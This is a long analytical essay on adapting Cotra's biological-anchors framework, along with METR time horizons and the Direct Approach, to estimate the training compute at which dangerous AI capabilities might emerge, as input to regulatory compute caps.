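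Her main reason is the gap in experience between people and the neural networks of 2020. Even OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2, which needed far less practice than AlphaStar, played for about 200 human lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful expectations from evolution about faces, language or physical objects. Cotra also treats training as manufacturing a mind, and manufacturing is one of the things people do worst compared with nature. A rough survey by her adviser Paul Christiano found that human-made artefacts typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts but use only 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run. She admits she chose the figure of three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily", and she gives it a standard deviation of about five.

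For a single skill, the time a specialist spends learning it is the natural substitute for a lifetime. Someone who practises for 2,000 hours a year for ten years accumulates 7.2×10^7 seconds, during which the brain does about 7×10^22 FLOP. Cotra's thousandfold adjustment raises this to 7×10^25, between the European threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in the revoked American order. A one-year course gives a tenth as much.

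These figures leave out everything the specialist knew on the first day, so they are less useful than they look. A trainee in network security can already read, reason, use a keyboard and predict how a careless colleague will behave. Including the years spent learning those things brings the total back to about 10^24 FLOP before adjustment, the same as for any other adult. A 20-year-old expert has used less compute than a 32-year-old, but the difference is under half an order of magnitude. A lifetime anchor therefore gives nearly the same estimate for every adult skill, and the specialist's own training measures only what has to be added to an adult mind.

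The added amount does correspond to the further training of an AI model that already has general abilities. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on such training. But their limit applies to whichever base model a developer starts from, and the specialist's years would help in setting it only if that model were about as capable as an untrained adult.

We can check the specialist version against AlphaStar. If a professional StarCraft player practises full-time for five years, their brain does about 4×10^22 FLOP in that time. The thousandfold adjustment raises this to 4×10^25, about 400 times what AlphaStar used. AlphaStar reached human level with a network far smaller than a brain and far more practice than any human player has had. These differences happened to partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect either to be the same size for another skill. The image-recognition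 estimate was too high by a similar factor, but AI mastered both skills early, and a brain-based method will tend to overestimate the compute for such skills. The two cases cannot show how far off the method would be for a skill AI acquires late.

### The genome

The human genome contains about 7.5×10^8 bytes of information, and Cotra's genome anchor uses that number as the parameter count of a transformative model. Her reasoning is that evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for growing large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. She keeps the model's computation at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, assumes that each training example lasts between one and 32 subjective years, and gets a median training compute of about 3×10^33 FLOP.

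She is sceptical of her own hypothesis. The model it describes would do millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks do at most about a hundred, and designing one would probably require a much better understanding of how genes build a brain. She also uses video games to test the hypothesis. Mice and people have genomes of nearly the same size, so under the hypothesis a model that learned video games as well as a person could have the same 7.5×10^8 parameters and run on a fraction of a mouse's computation. Training it on one hour-long example per parameter would take about 2.7×10^23 FLOP and cost about $2.25 million. Developers had tried to build models that learn games that quickly and had not succeeded, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

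The same test shows why the genome is no help with narrower skills, since it gives one number for mice and people despite their very different abilities. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives a reason to expect this in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The genome, which he puts at 400 megabytes against Cotra's 750, is much too small to specify the brain's connections, which number around 10^14. At most it can describe the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some instincts. He therefore treats evolution as a search for a good way to design and train a network, while the training itself happens within a lifetime.

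If he is right, no stretch of DNA corresponds to chemistry or programming. The closest match would be the genetic differences between people, which he says compress to about four megabytes. Those differences could affect how quickly someone learns a skill, but everything specific to the skill would still come from experience. Of the four biological quantities, the genome is the least likely to have a counterpart for a single capability.

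### Evolution and the world it happened in

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates the total computation done by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would do 10^25 FLOP every second and 10^41 over the whole period. By her estimate, all the human brains alive today do slightly less computation per second than these animals would have.

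Cotra thinks engineers could improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations or a clearer signal of which individuals are doing well. She left the median at 10^41 FLOP anyway, partly to make up for omissions such as evolution before true neurons.

Counting only the evolution that happened after a skill appeared is a poor way to retarget this anchor, because it leaves out the earlier evolution that the skill depends on. Suppose that abstract reasoning is 100,000 years old and that a million people were alive at any time. Their brains would have done about 3×10^33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's total, but those brains were already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. For newer skills, the count can be zero. Computers have existed for less than a century, so natural selection has had no time to shape an ability to break into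 them, but that skill still takes training.

Another objection is that Cotra's total counts only the computation inside nervous systems, while rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating some version of the world animals evolved in, with its terrain, weather, predators and rivals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to estimate how much this matters. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun would need a complex environment, a large space of possible brain designs, and simulated bodies to connect the two, and that running all of this could be a significant part of the total compute, though she did not put a number on it. Nuño Sempere's estimates for the environment range from about 5×10^27 to at least 4×10^29 FLOP, a negligible fraction of Cotra's 10^41. Another critic proposed simulating the whole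 Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10^60 FLOP.

Erdil based his estimate on energy rather than simulation. He took all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun, assumed the most efficient computation physics allows, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was too high because living things are far less efficient. They got 6×10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of a human brain and 2×10^40 using that of a whole human body, the latter slightly below Cotra's number.

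They had hoped to improve on Sempere's estimate but gave up after about twenty hours. The hard part was deciding how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. Any answer would be speculation about what evolution might have needed, whereas the anchor was appealing because it relied on what actually happened.

Adding a few orders of magnitude for the environment to the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP would make little practical difference, because nobody expects to train a model that way soon. Leaving the environment out could matter more for a narrow skill. If simulating the environment took 10^28 FLOP, that would be negligible next to the evolution anchor but a thousand times larger than an estimate of 10^25 FLOP for the model itself. Cotra's formula for the neural-network hypotheses also has no term for the environment.

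How much this matters depends on the skill. To practise attacking computers, a model needs other computers running ordinary software, which takes little compute compared with running a large network. Much of that work isn't floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP count would miss it anyway. To learn how living cells respond to a change, a model needs either laboratory measurements or a detailed simulation of cells, which could take more compute than the model does. The measurements take money and time but no FLOP, and a developer who lacked them might not get the capability however much training compute they used.

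### Skills that evolution neglected

Erdil's essay gives a reason to think that, relative to the brain, machines need less compute for some skills than for others. It builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines but the perception and movement that any toddler manages are hard.

He estimates the brain's lifetime computation at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. By 2024, leading AI systems had already used more compute than that, and far more data. He argues that they would outperform people at every task if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. He expects this advantage to be largest in abilities that are old enough for natural selection to have had time to improve them and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning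 is too recent. Communication is old, but he thinks that being good at it brought little benefit in species whose other members were bad at it.

Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if evolution did little to optimise it and if developers can supply much more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. His examples include software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, among them AI research. He expects the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Since the selection pressure on a skill is hard to observe, he suggests using the gap between the best people and the average person after the same amount of training as a proxy. Evolution leaves little variation in traits it has optimised heavily, so a wide gap suggests that it has optimised the skill little.

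He claims that such skills will come earlier, which implies that they need less compute if training compute grows steadily and nothing else holds a skill back. But he also says that a lack of good data can delay a skill evolution ignored, and in that case we could learn nothing about compute from its late arrival. Still, his argument suggests changing Cotra's lifetime anchor, in which she multiplied the brain's computation by a thousand for every purpose. If the brain's advantage varies from skill to skill, that factor should be large for handling objects and much smaller, perhaps less than one, for writing software.

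Computer intrusion looks like one of the skills that evolution neglected. It is far too new for natural selection to have improved it, and it is closely related to software engineering, for which programmers have published a great deal of code. Help with biological weapons is a mixed case, because the knowledge is recent and largely written down but laboratory work takes trained manual skill. Deception is harder to classify. Cotra suggested that early humans gained by outwitting their enemies, and if they did, evolution has been improving the skill for a long time. Erdil's view that social communication came under little selection pressure until recently suggests the opposite. Neither offers evidence that would settle the question.

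*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and machines. Researchers tend to forget tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks, on which people and machines differ, will fit the paradox whether or not it is true in general. The essay also questions the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning may depend on common sense that animals acquired over hundreds of millions of years. Vision, which used to be a standard example of a hard problem, improved abruptly around 2012 when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips.

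The missing tasks are a smaller problem for Erdil than for the popular form of the paradox, because he only needs to rank tasks that people do and he describes his picture as speculative. The history of vision is a bigger problem. Sight has been evolving for longer than almost any other ability, yet machines could recognise objects years before they could hold a conversation. His second condition may explain this, because the internet supplied millions of labelled photographs, but then the explanation depends much more on data than on evolution.

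*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests instead that reasoning is hard for AI when a machine can't check its answers quickly. A chess program learns at once whether it has won, but nobody can give immediate, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. This criterion ranks the dangerous skills in much the same order as Erdil does, because an attempt to break into a practice computer succeeds or fails within seconds or hours, while a biological experiment may take weeks. So there are two independent reasons to expect cyber capabilities at less training compute than laboratory ones, but neither provides an estimate in FLOP.

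### Models with no counterpart in the brain

Brain comparisons don't apply to specialised biology models. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, according to its developers. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2×10^24 FLOP at the usual six FLOP per parameter per letter. Both are well above the 10^23 FLOP at which the American order required reports on such models.

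ESM3's training compute equals Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure, but the match is a meaningless coincidence. ESM3 learned to complete protein sequences, which a person would not become good at even after 32 years of training. This is a reason to be cautious about similar coincidences, such as the match between thirty years of brain activity and the compute used for GPT-4.

Evolution supplies these models with data. Natural selection has already tested an immense number of proteins and kept the ones that worked, and a developer who trains on their sequences benefits from that search without using any of the 10^41 FLOP. This may be why the models needed so little compute, though the comparison with a human-like mind is loose at best. The compute of the largest existing model doesn't by itself show whether a dangerous ability appears above or below that level. Only laboratory tests of models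 of different sizes could show that.

### Whether brain computation means anything without the algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents his criticism as a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with Moravec in 1988. Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then. He was nearly right about the computers, which reached that speed in 2008.

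According to Yudkowsky, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to design minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about the amount needed at each level of knowledge. The brain is one possible design, and he expects it to be an inefficient one. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so it has to do in parallel what a chip can often do sequentially in fewer steps. He also estimates that it uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computation. He thinks someone who really understood cognition could build an equally capable mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain.

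Karnofsky accepts much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute trial and error whose cost Cotra estimates, and that she leaves out factors sure to be important. Her model is looser than a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and give a best estimate. Hers estimates when the world could afford to train transformative AI even by an extravagant method, and he argues that it would be surprising if nobody had found any way to do it decades after that. On that basis he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

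Yudkowsky objects that the idea of a bound assumes the extravagant method would work at all. He suspected in 2021 that a very large version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, which now looks wrong. Astral Codex Ten's look back at the forecast credits Cotra with foreseeing how far scaling would go. It puts current expert dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, earlier than the 2050s, where she centred her forecast. An upper bound is still correct if the event comes a decade or more earlier, so the record so far fits Karnofsky's reading better than a literal one.

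His reading also applies, with little change, to narrower targets, at least for skills a person can exercise through a computer. A model that could do everything a remote worker can do could carry out a cyberattack, so the onset compute for cyberattacks cannot be higher than the onset compute for all remote work. This upper bound requires no research into the skill itself. It fails for abilities no human has, since a perfect virtual human would predict proteins as poorly as real people do, and for uplift when the obstacle is the person being helped. Cotra's lowest median is about 10^28 FLOP, above every cap that Scher and colleagues or Aguirre proposed, so the bound gives no reason to prefer a cap of 10^24 to one of 10^27.

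Choosing between those numbers requires a lower bound, and Yudkowsky's objection is hardest to answer here. He claimed that a better algorithm could need far less compute than the brain. For general intelligence, that was an argument about designs nobody had built, but people have built such algorithms for narrow skills. Arithmetic, chess and protein structure prediction each needed a tiny fraction of the brain's compute once someone had the right method, and measuring neurons would not have revealed that fraction beforehand. If some dangerous capability is like these skills, an amount of training compute that is safe with today's methods could become unsafe when someone finds a better method.

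## Training data and the length of a task

Cotra's three neural-network hypotheses all assume the same network, about ten times the size of a brain, yet their medians run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The difference comes from how much experience each hypothesis counts as one training example. Her reasons for expecting long examples apply to a model that learns the way people do, but may not apply to a model that only has to be good at one dangerous task.

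### Cotra's formula

For the neural-network and genome hypotheses, Cotra estimates training compute with one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

F is the number of FLOP the network does per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. She gets both from biology. Training a network with P parameters takes K × P^a examples. She uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for a, and took the 0.8 largely from a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience in one example, measured in subjective seconds.

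AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* quotes a more precise definition of H from an earlier part of her report. Training makes small changes to a model, and H is how much data the model must process, on average, before anyone can tell with a given level of confidence whether a change made it better or worse.

Cotra gave Filan several examples of how long a task can last before the learner gets feedback. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word, so one training example is a single word. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student might spend an hour on a hard maths problem before looking up the answer. In the longest example, an animal lives for years and either reproduces or doesn't.

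A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If the labels on a set of photographs are often wrong, a model needs more photographs, but it can process them all at once. By contrast, the steps in making a pot of coffee must be done in order, and nobody can judge the result until the last one is finished. Cotra was willing to assume that feedback on future tasks would be about as noisy as on existing ones, but she expected horizons to get longer. In 2015, programs that played Atari games looked about seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft looked several minutes ahead.

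With her central values of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^14 parameters, the formula requires about 6.5×10^14 examples. The total is therefore about 6.5×10^30 FLOP for each second of H.

GPT-3 provides a rough check. It has 175 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 1.7×10^12 examples, and Cotra's usual ratio gives about 30 FLOP per subjective second for each parameter. If one example is a single token, or about a third of a subjective second, training should take about 3×10^24 FLOP, ten times the actual figure of about 3×10^23. But GPT-3 trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and if one example is a whole passage, the formula gives about 6×10^27, or 20,000 times too much. The single token fits better because GPT-3 got feedback on every token. H can't be checked this way for a skill that nobody has yet trained a model to perform, because the actual training compute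 is unknown.

### The three ranges and the six weights

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s mattered most overall, because every hypothesis uses it, and that H came second. She divided the possible values of H into short, medium and long ranges, treated each range as a separate hypothesis, and gave equal probability to each order of magnitude within a range.

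| Hypothesis | Length of one example | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 10^6 seconds (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10^41 | 10% |
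| More than any of these | Not used | No estimate | 10% |

The 8.8 hours in the long range appears to be a slip. Cotra says that each range covers three orders of magnitude and that the long one has a median of about a year, and both statements require it to start at 10^6 seconds. Epoch AI's summary does start it there. (The summary also gives the short range 15% and the long one 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.)

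She regards the long horizon as a "naive default" and thinks there is an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would work with 2020 algorithms. She gives the medium range the most weight because she expects developers to find ways of shortening examples by two or three orders of magnitude. The short range gets 20% partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She gives the lifetime hypothesis little weight partly because, if so little compute were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already.

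Cotra also tried giving all the hypotheses equal weight. She told Filan that this hardly changed the median date for transformative AI but gave a quite different probability of its arriving within five or ten years. The choice of weights therefore matters more for setting a compute cap, which depends on the low end of the distribution, than for forecasting the median.

A retargeted model would need a smaller network as well as shorter examples to bring its estimate within the range of the proposed caps. Even if each example lasted one second, Cotra's transformative network would need about 6.5×10^30 FLOP, more than 6,000 times Aguirre's cap of 10^27.

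### Why a transformative model might need long examples

Cotra claims that developers would have to train a transformative model on the task of learning itself, and that this would require long examples. To see whether a change had made the model a better learner, they would have to watch it learn something, which might take months of the model's subjective time.

Cotra supports this with evidence from animals. Dogs learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and circus animals learn complex behaviours over weeks or months. She infers that natural selection improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. The feedback in natural selection comes when an animal reproduces or fails to, and over most of the relevant history an average generation probably lasted several months or years. She therefore starts from a horizon of months or years, but allows that the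 true value could be much lower.

She also lists several ways to get by with shorter examples:

- A model can imitate experts, or people can reward individual steps that they expect to pay off later.
- Developers can train a model on short pieces of reasoning and then combine them into a long chain.
- Some skills may extend to longer tasks without further training, in the way that someone who learns the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
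- Some jobs consist of separate problems that take hours or days each. Cotra's examples are venture capital, law, consulting, IT, security and medicine.
- The model may only have to act at the start of a long process and wait for the result.

Most skills also mix short and long parts. Cotra puts the length of a Dota 2 game at about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program played well with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

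In her calculations, the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture of example lengths. Suppose training covers examples from one second to a billion seconds long, and developers devote a fixed share of the data to the shortest ones, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She said she was very uncertain which was closer to the truth, and that differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement among the people she had talked to about timelines.

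### Whether a narrow skill needs long examples

If a dangerous skill doesn't require the model to learn something new while it works, the argument from evolution no longer applies. Cotra reached a similar conclusion in 2022, when her estimate of H fell because she lowered her target. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) explains that she had seen little evidence in the previous two years that training a model to learn like a person took less compute than she had thought.

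Advising a novice is a good candidate for training on short examples, because the model mostly has to recall and explain what people have already written. Writing malicious software is another, because it resembles ordinary programming and a computer can test the result quickly. The case is less clear for a long intrusion, but Cotra mentions security as a job made up of separate problems, which suggests that examples lasting hours or days might be enough.

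When a model is trained to plan laboratory projects, each experiment can take weeks to give a result. But the horizon length H counts the model's subjective time, and the model doesn't need to run while cells grow. If it spends ten minutes choosing each experiment, H could be close to ten minutes. The wait would still slow training, and more computing power wouldn't shorten it.

A small share of long examples can raise the estimate. If 1% of the training examples for some skill had to be a week long, those alone would bring the average length to about 6,000 seconds. That is nearly 200 times the 32 seconds in the middle of Cotra's short range, and training compute would rise by the same factor.

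Cotra's weights also have to change. The genome and evolution hypotheses estimate the compute needed to find a mind that learns as well as a human one, so they have little bearing on skills that don't require such a mind. The lifetime hypothesis gives much the same estimate for every adult skill. The market argument against low estimates is also weaker, because companies have no commercial reason to train a model that is good at crime, and tests of existing models are better evidence of whether low estimates are right. The 10% left over from her weights now has to cover skills that no amount of compute would produce.

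The simplest fix is to keep only the three neural-network hypotheses and scale up their weights so that they total 100%. This gives 31% to the short range, 46% to the medium and 23% to the long, with a median H of about five hours. But these proportions still reflect Cotra's belief that a transformative model probably has to learn like a person.

A better approach is to estimate directly how likely the skill is to require this. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks a skill would almost always stay close to familiar material and assigns 80% to the short range, 15% to the medium and 5% to the long. The median H falls to about 75 seconds, and training compute falls by more than two orders of magnitude, even with the network unchanged. When Cotra spoke to Filan, nobody had directly studied effective horizon length, and she said that studying it would be the most valuable scaling research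 for improving her forecast.

### How many examples a network needs

Estimates of the other part of the data requirement, K × P^a, have changed since 2020. Cotra set the exponent a at 0.8, which meant that larger networks needed fewer examples per parameter. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla paper after its model, found that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

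Cotra took this as a reason to expect a transformative model to need more data. One reader of her *Two year update* objected that a better training recipe can't increase the compute needed to reach a goal, because developers can keep using the old one. Another reader replied that it depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the network must be the size of a brain, the new rule requires more data than the old one. If the network only has to reach a certain level of performance, developers can reach it with less compute by training a smaller network on more data. The second assumption suits narrow skills better, because there is no particular reason for the network to be the size of a brain.

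The correction also matters less for small networks. Cotra's formula gives about 2 examples per parameter for her transformative model and about 22 for a network with 3×10^9 parameters. The Chinchilla rule gives roughly 30 tokens per parameter at any size. If one token is one example, the data requirement rises about fourteenfold for the transformative model but by less than 50% for the smaller network.

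### Learning a new video game

Cotra estimates that it would take about 2×10^25 FLOP to train a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person. This is the only estimate in her report for a narrower ability that still needs human-like learning.

Her printed formula uses 10^11, the number of FLOP per subjective second, where it should use 3×10^9, the number of parameters. As printed, it gives 1.1×10^12 training examples instead of 6.5×10^10, about sixteen times too many. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would then cost about $4 billion instead of the $200 million she states, so the 10^11 is almost certainly a typing error.

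Cotra's weakest assumption is that one example lasts an hour. If feedback on each second of play were enough, the same network would need only about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. She proposed an experiment to Filan that could test this. Developers would train a model on many levels of a puzzle game, where each level takes good players about an hour and gives no score until the player succeeds. They could then compare the compute used with the formula's estimate for a horizon of 30 minutes or an hour. If training took much less, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons.

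ARC-AGI-3 is a related public test in which AI systems must work out unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for the new model on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

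The March result doesn't show that Cotra's estimate was too low. GPT-4 had used about 2×10^25 FLOP three years earlier, and larger models followed, yet none of them could do much with these games. But those models spent most of their training on text, whereas her figure is for a network that spends all of it learning to learn games. With the right training, 2×10^25 FLOP might still have been enough.

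GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't confirm the estimate either. Testing the estimate would require knowing how much compute went into the ability to learn games, but a developer's total would include the compute for everything else the model learned. Developers also had better algorithms than in 2020, and may have trained on similar games once the test was public. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, so part of the result depends on the software around the model.

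The speed of the improvement is more informative. The training compute of notable models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or only about a doubling every six months. If the March and September models were near that trend, extra compute alone is unlikely to explain the rise, unless models happened to cross a sharp threshold in 2026. A formula based only on network size and the amount of data would leave out whatever else changed.

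### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon looks like a measurement of H, since both describe the length of a task in units of time. AI Futures Project traces the idea of horizons to Cotra's report and uses her definition to explain why extra time helps people with a hard task but stops helping an AI once the task is beyond its horizon.

But METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete, while H is the amount of experience in one training example. A model can learn from very short examples and then complete long tasks, just as a student can learn arithmetic from short sums and use it to do a company's accounts.

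Treating METR's time horizon as H gives estimates of training compute that are far too high. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a network the size of GPT-3 needed 12-hour training examples, Cotra's formula would put its training compute at about 4×10^29 FLOP. Even if training compute had grown fivefold every year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, it would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by 2026, more than a hundred times less.

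The comparison gives indirect evidence about H. If developers reached 12-hour software tasks with far less compute than 12-hour examples would require, then either most of the training used much shorter examples or the formula overestimates how many examples are needed. The first possibility would support Cotra's suggestion that short skills can transfer to long tasks, at least in software. Training may still have included some long examples, because developers may also reward models for completing whole tasks.

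### Time horizons and training compute

Time horizons can't replace H in Cotra's formula, but researchers can relate them directly to training compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the steady growth of both time horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. Under these assumptions, the time horizon follows a power law, so multiplying training compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If the growth rate of compute halved, the growth rate of time horizons would also halve.

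They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The Llama models had all trained on the same amount of text, and correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

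Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. Their theory also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve, an assumption that would fail if AI systems began to speed up AI research on their own.

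They used the model mainly for forecasting. Based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028, they expected a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they expected a delay of seven years.

To estimate the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, it helps to know how much time horizons lengthen as compute increases. Growth rates imply a rough value. Time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, then effective compute, the product of the two, grew about sixteenfold. Ten times more training compute with the same algorithms would then lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 2.7, and doubling the time horizon would take about five times the compute. If time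 horizons now double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, and the other rates are unchanged, doubling the time horizon would take only about 2.5 times the compute.

This gives a way to estimate, without referring to the brain, the training compute at which a capability becomes dangerous. One would choose the length of task that makes the capability dangerous, then find the compute at which models should be able to complete tasks of that length. An error in the chosen length produces a proportionally larger error in compute. Someone who chooses a 40-hour working week when an 8-hour day would have been enough overestimates the compute by a factor of about 8 to 40.

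Measurements are also weakest for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it has more often guessed how long a person would take on the long ones. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A long cyberattack could easily take a skilled person longer than that.

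A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on large software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a gap of about 4-fold and thinks one well over 100-fold is plausible. With the slopes above, a 20-fold gap in task length corresponds to a 50- to 1,000-fold gap in training compute. An estimate of the training compute needed for cyberattacks, if based on METR's general software tasks, could therefore be too high by that much if success at breaking into a computer is as easy to check as the results of these large software tasks.

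## From prediction loss to indistinguishable behaviour: the Direct Approach

The Direct Approach converts a language model's prediction loss into the amount of text a judge needs to tell the model from a human expert. It doesn't rely on comparisons with brains or on the length of a training example. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, an idea that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, trace back to Alan Turing's imitation game. They don't claim the reverse, since a program can play Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a person's.

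### Prediction loss and what training can remove

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Developers average this loss over a large body of text.

The average can't reach zero, because people's word choices are partly unpredictable. Imagine a writer who uses only two words and picks between them by tossing a coin. A model that knows this gives each word 50% and has a loss of 0.69, and no model can do better in the long run. Information theorists call this minimum the entropy of the text. Now suppose a second model wrongly gives one word 80% and the other 20%. Its average loss is 0.92, and the extra 0.22 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the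 model's probabilities are from the writer's. In general:

Loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

More training can shrink only the divergence, so researchers also call it the reducible loss.

### How much text a judge needs

Suppose a judge knows the exact probabilities that the writer and the second model give to each word. The judge receives text from one of them, starts at even odds, and updates after every word. The word that the model favours is 1.6 times as likely to come from the model as from the writer, and the other word is 2.5 times as likely to come from the writer. If the writer produced the text, the logarithms of these ratios average 0.22 per word in the writer's favour. This is again the KL divergence, which is therefore the average amount of evidence in each word.

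The judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A judge who stops there is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the evidence collected averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Barnett and Besiroglu use the statistician Abraham Wald's theory of sequential tests to turn this into an average reading length:

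Tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / KL divergence

For the second model, the judge needs about eight words. If the model had been more accurate and given the two words 55% and 45%, the divergence would be 0.005 and the judge would need about 350 words. Halving the divergence always doubles the reading length.

Words in real text depend on the words before them, so they don't provide independent evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by modelling language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics stay the same throughout and that one long enough sample reveals them all. Under that assumption, the same formula holds for long texts. The formula also needs an approximation, which Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. Developers measure loss on human text, but a judge reading the model's text gathers evidence at a slightly different rate. Liu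 treats the two rates as equal once the model is close to the human.

Human judges don't know the exact probabilities, so they need more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge extracts a fixed fraction of the evidence in each token, and they call the inverse of that fraction the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs, on average, 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, whether they underweight every clue or notice only one in 50.

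The k-performance of a model is the number of tokens that such a judge needs on average:

k ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / KL divergence

The Direct Approach uses chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 of a program's moves to tell it from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end before that, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

### From training compute to loss

To connect k to compute, Barnett and Besiroglu use the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

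Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

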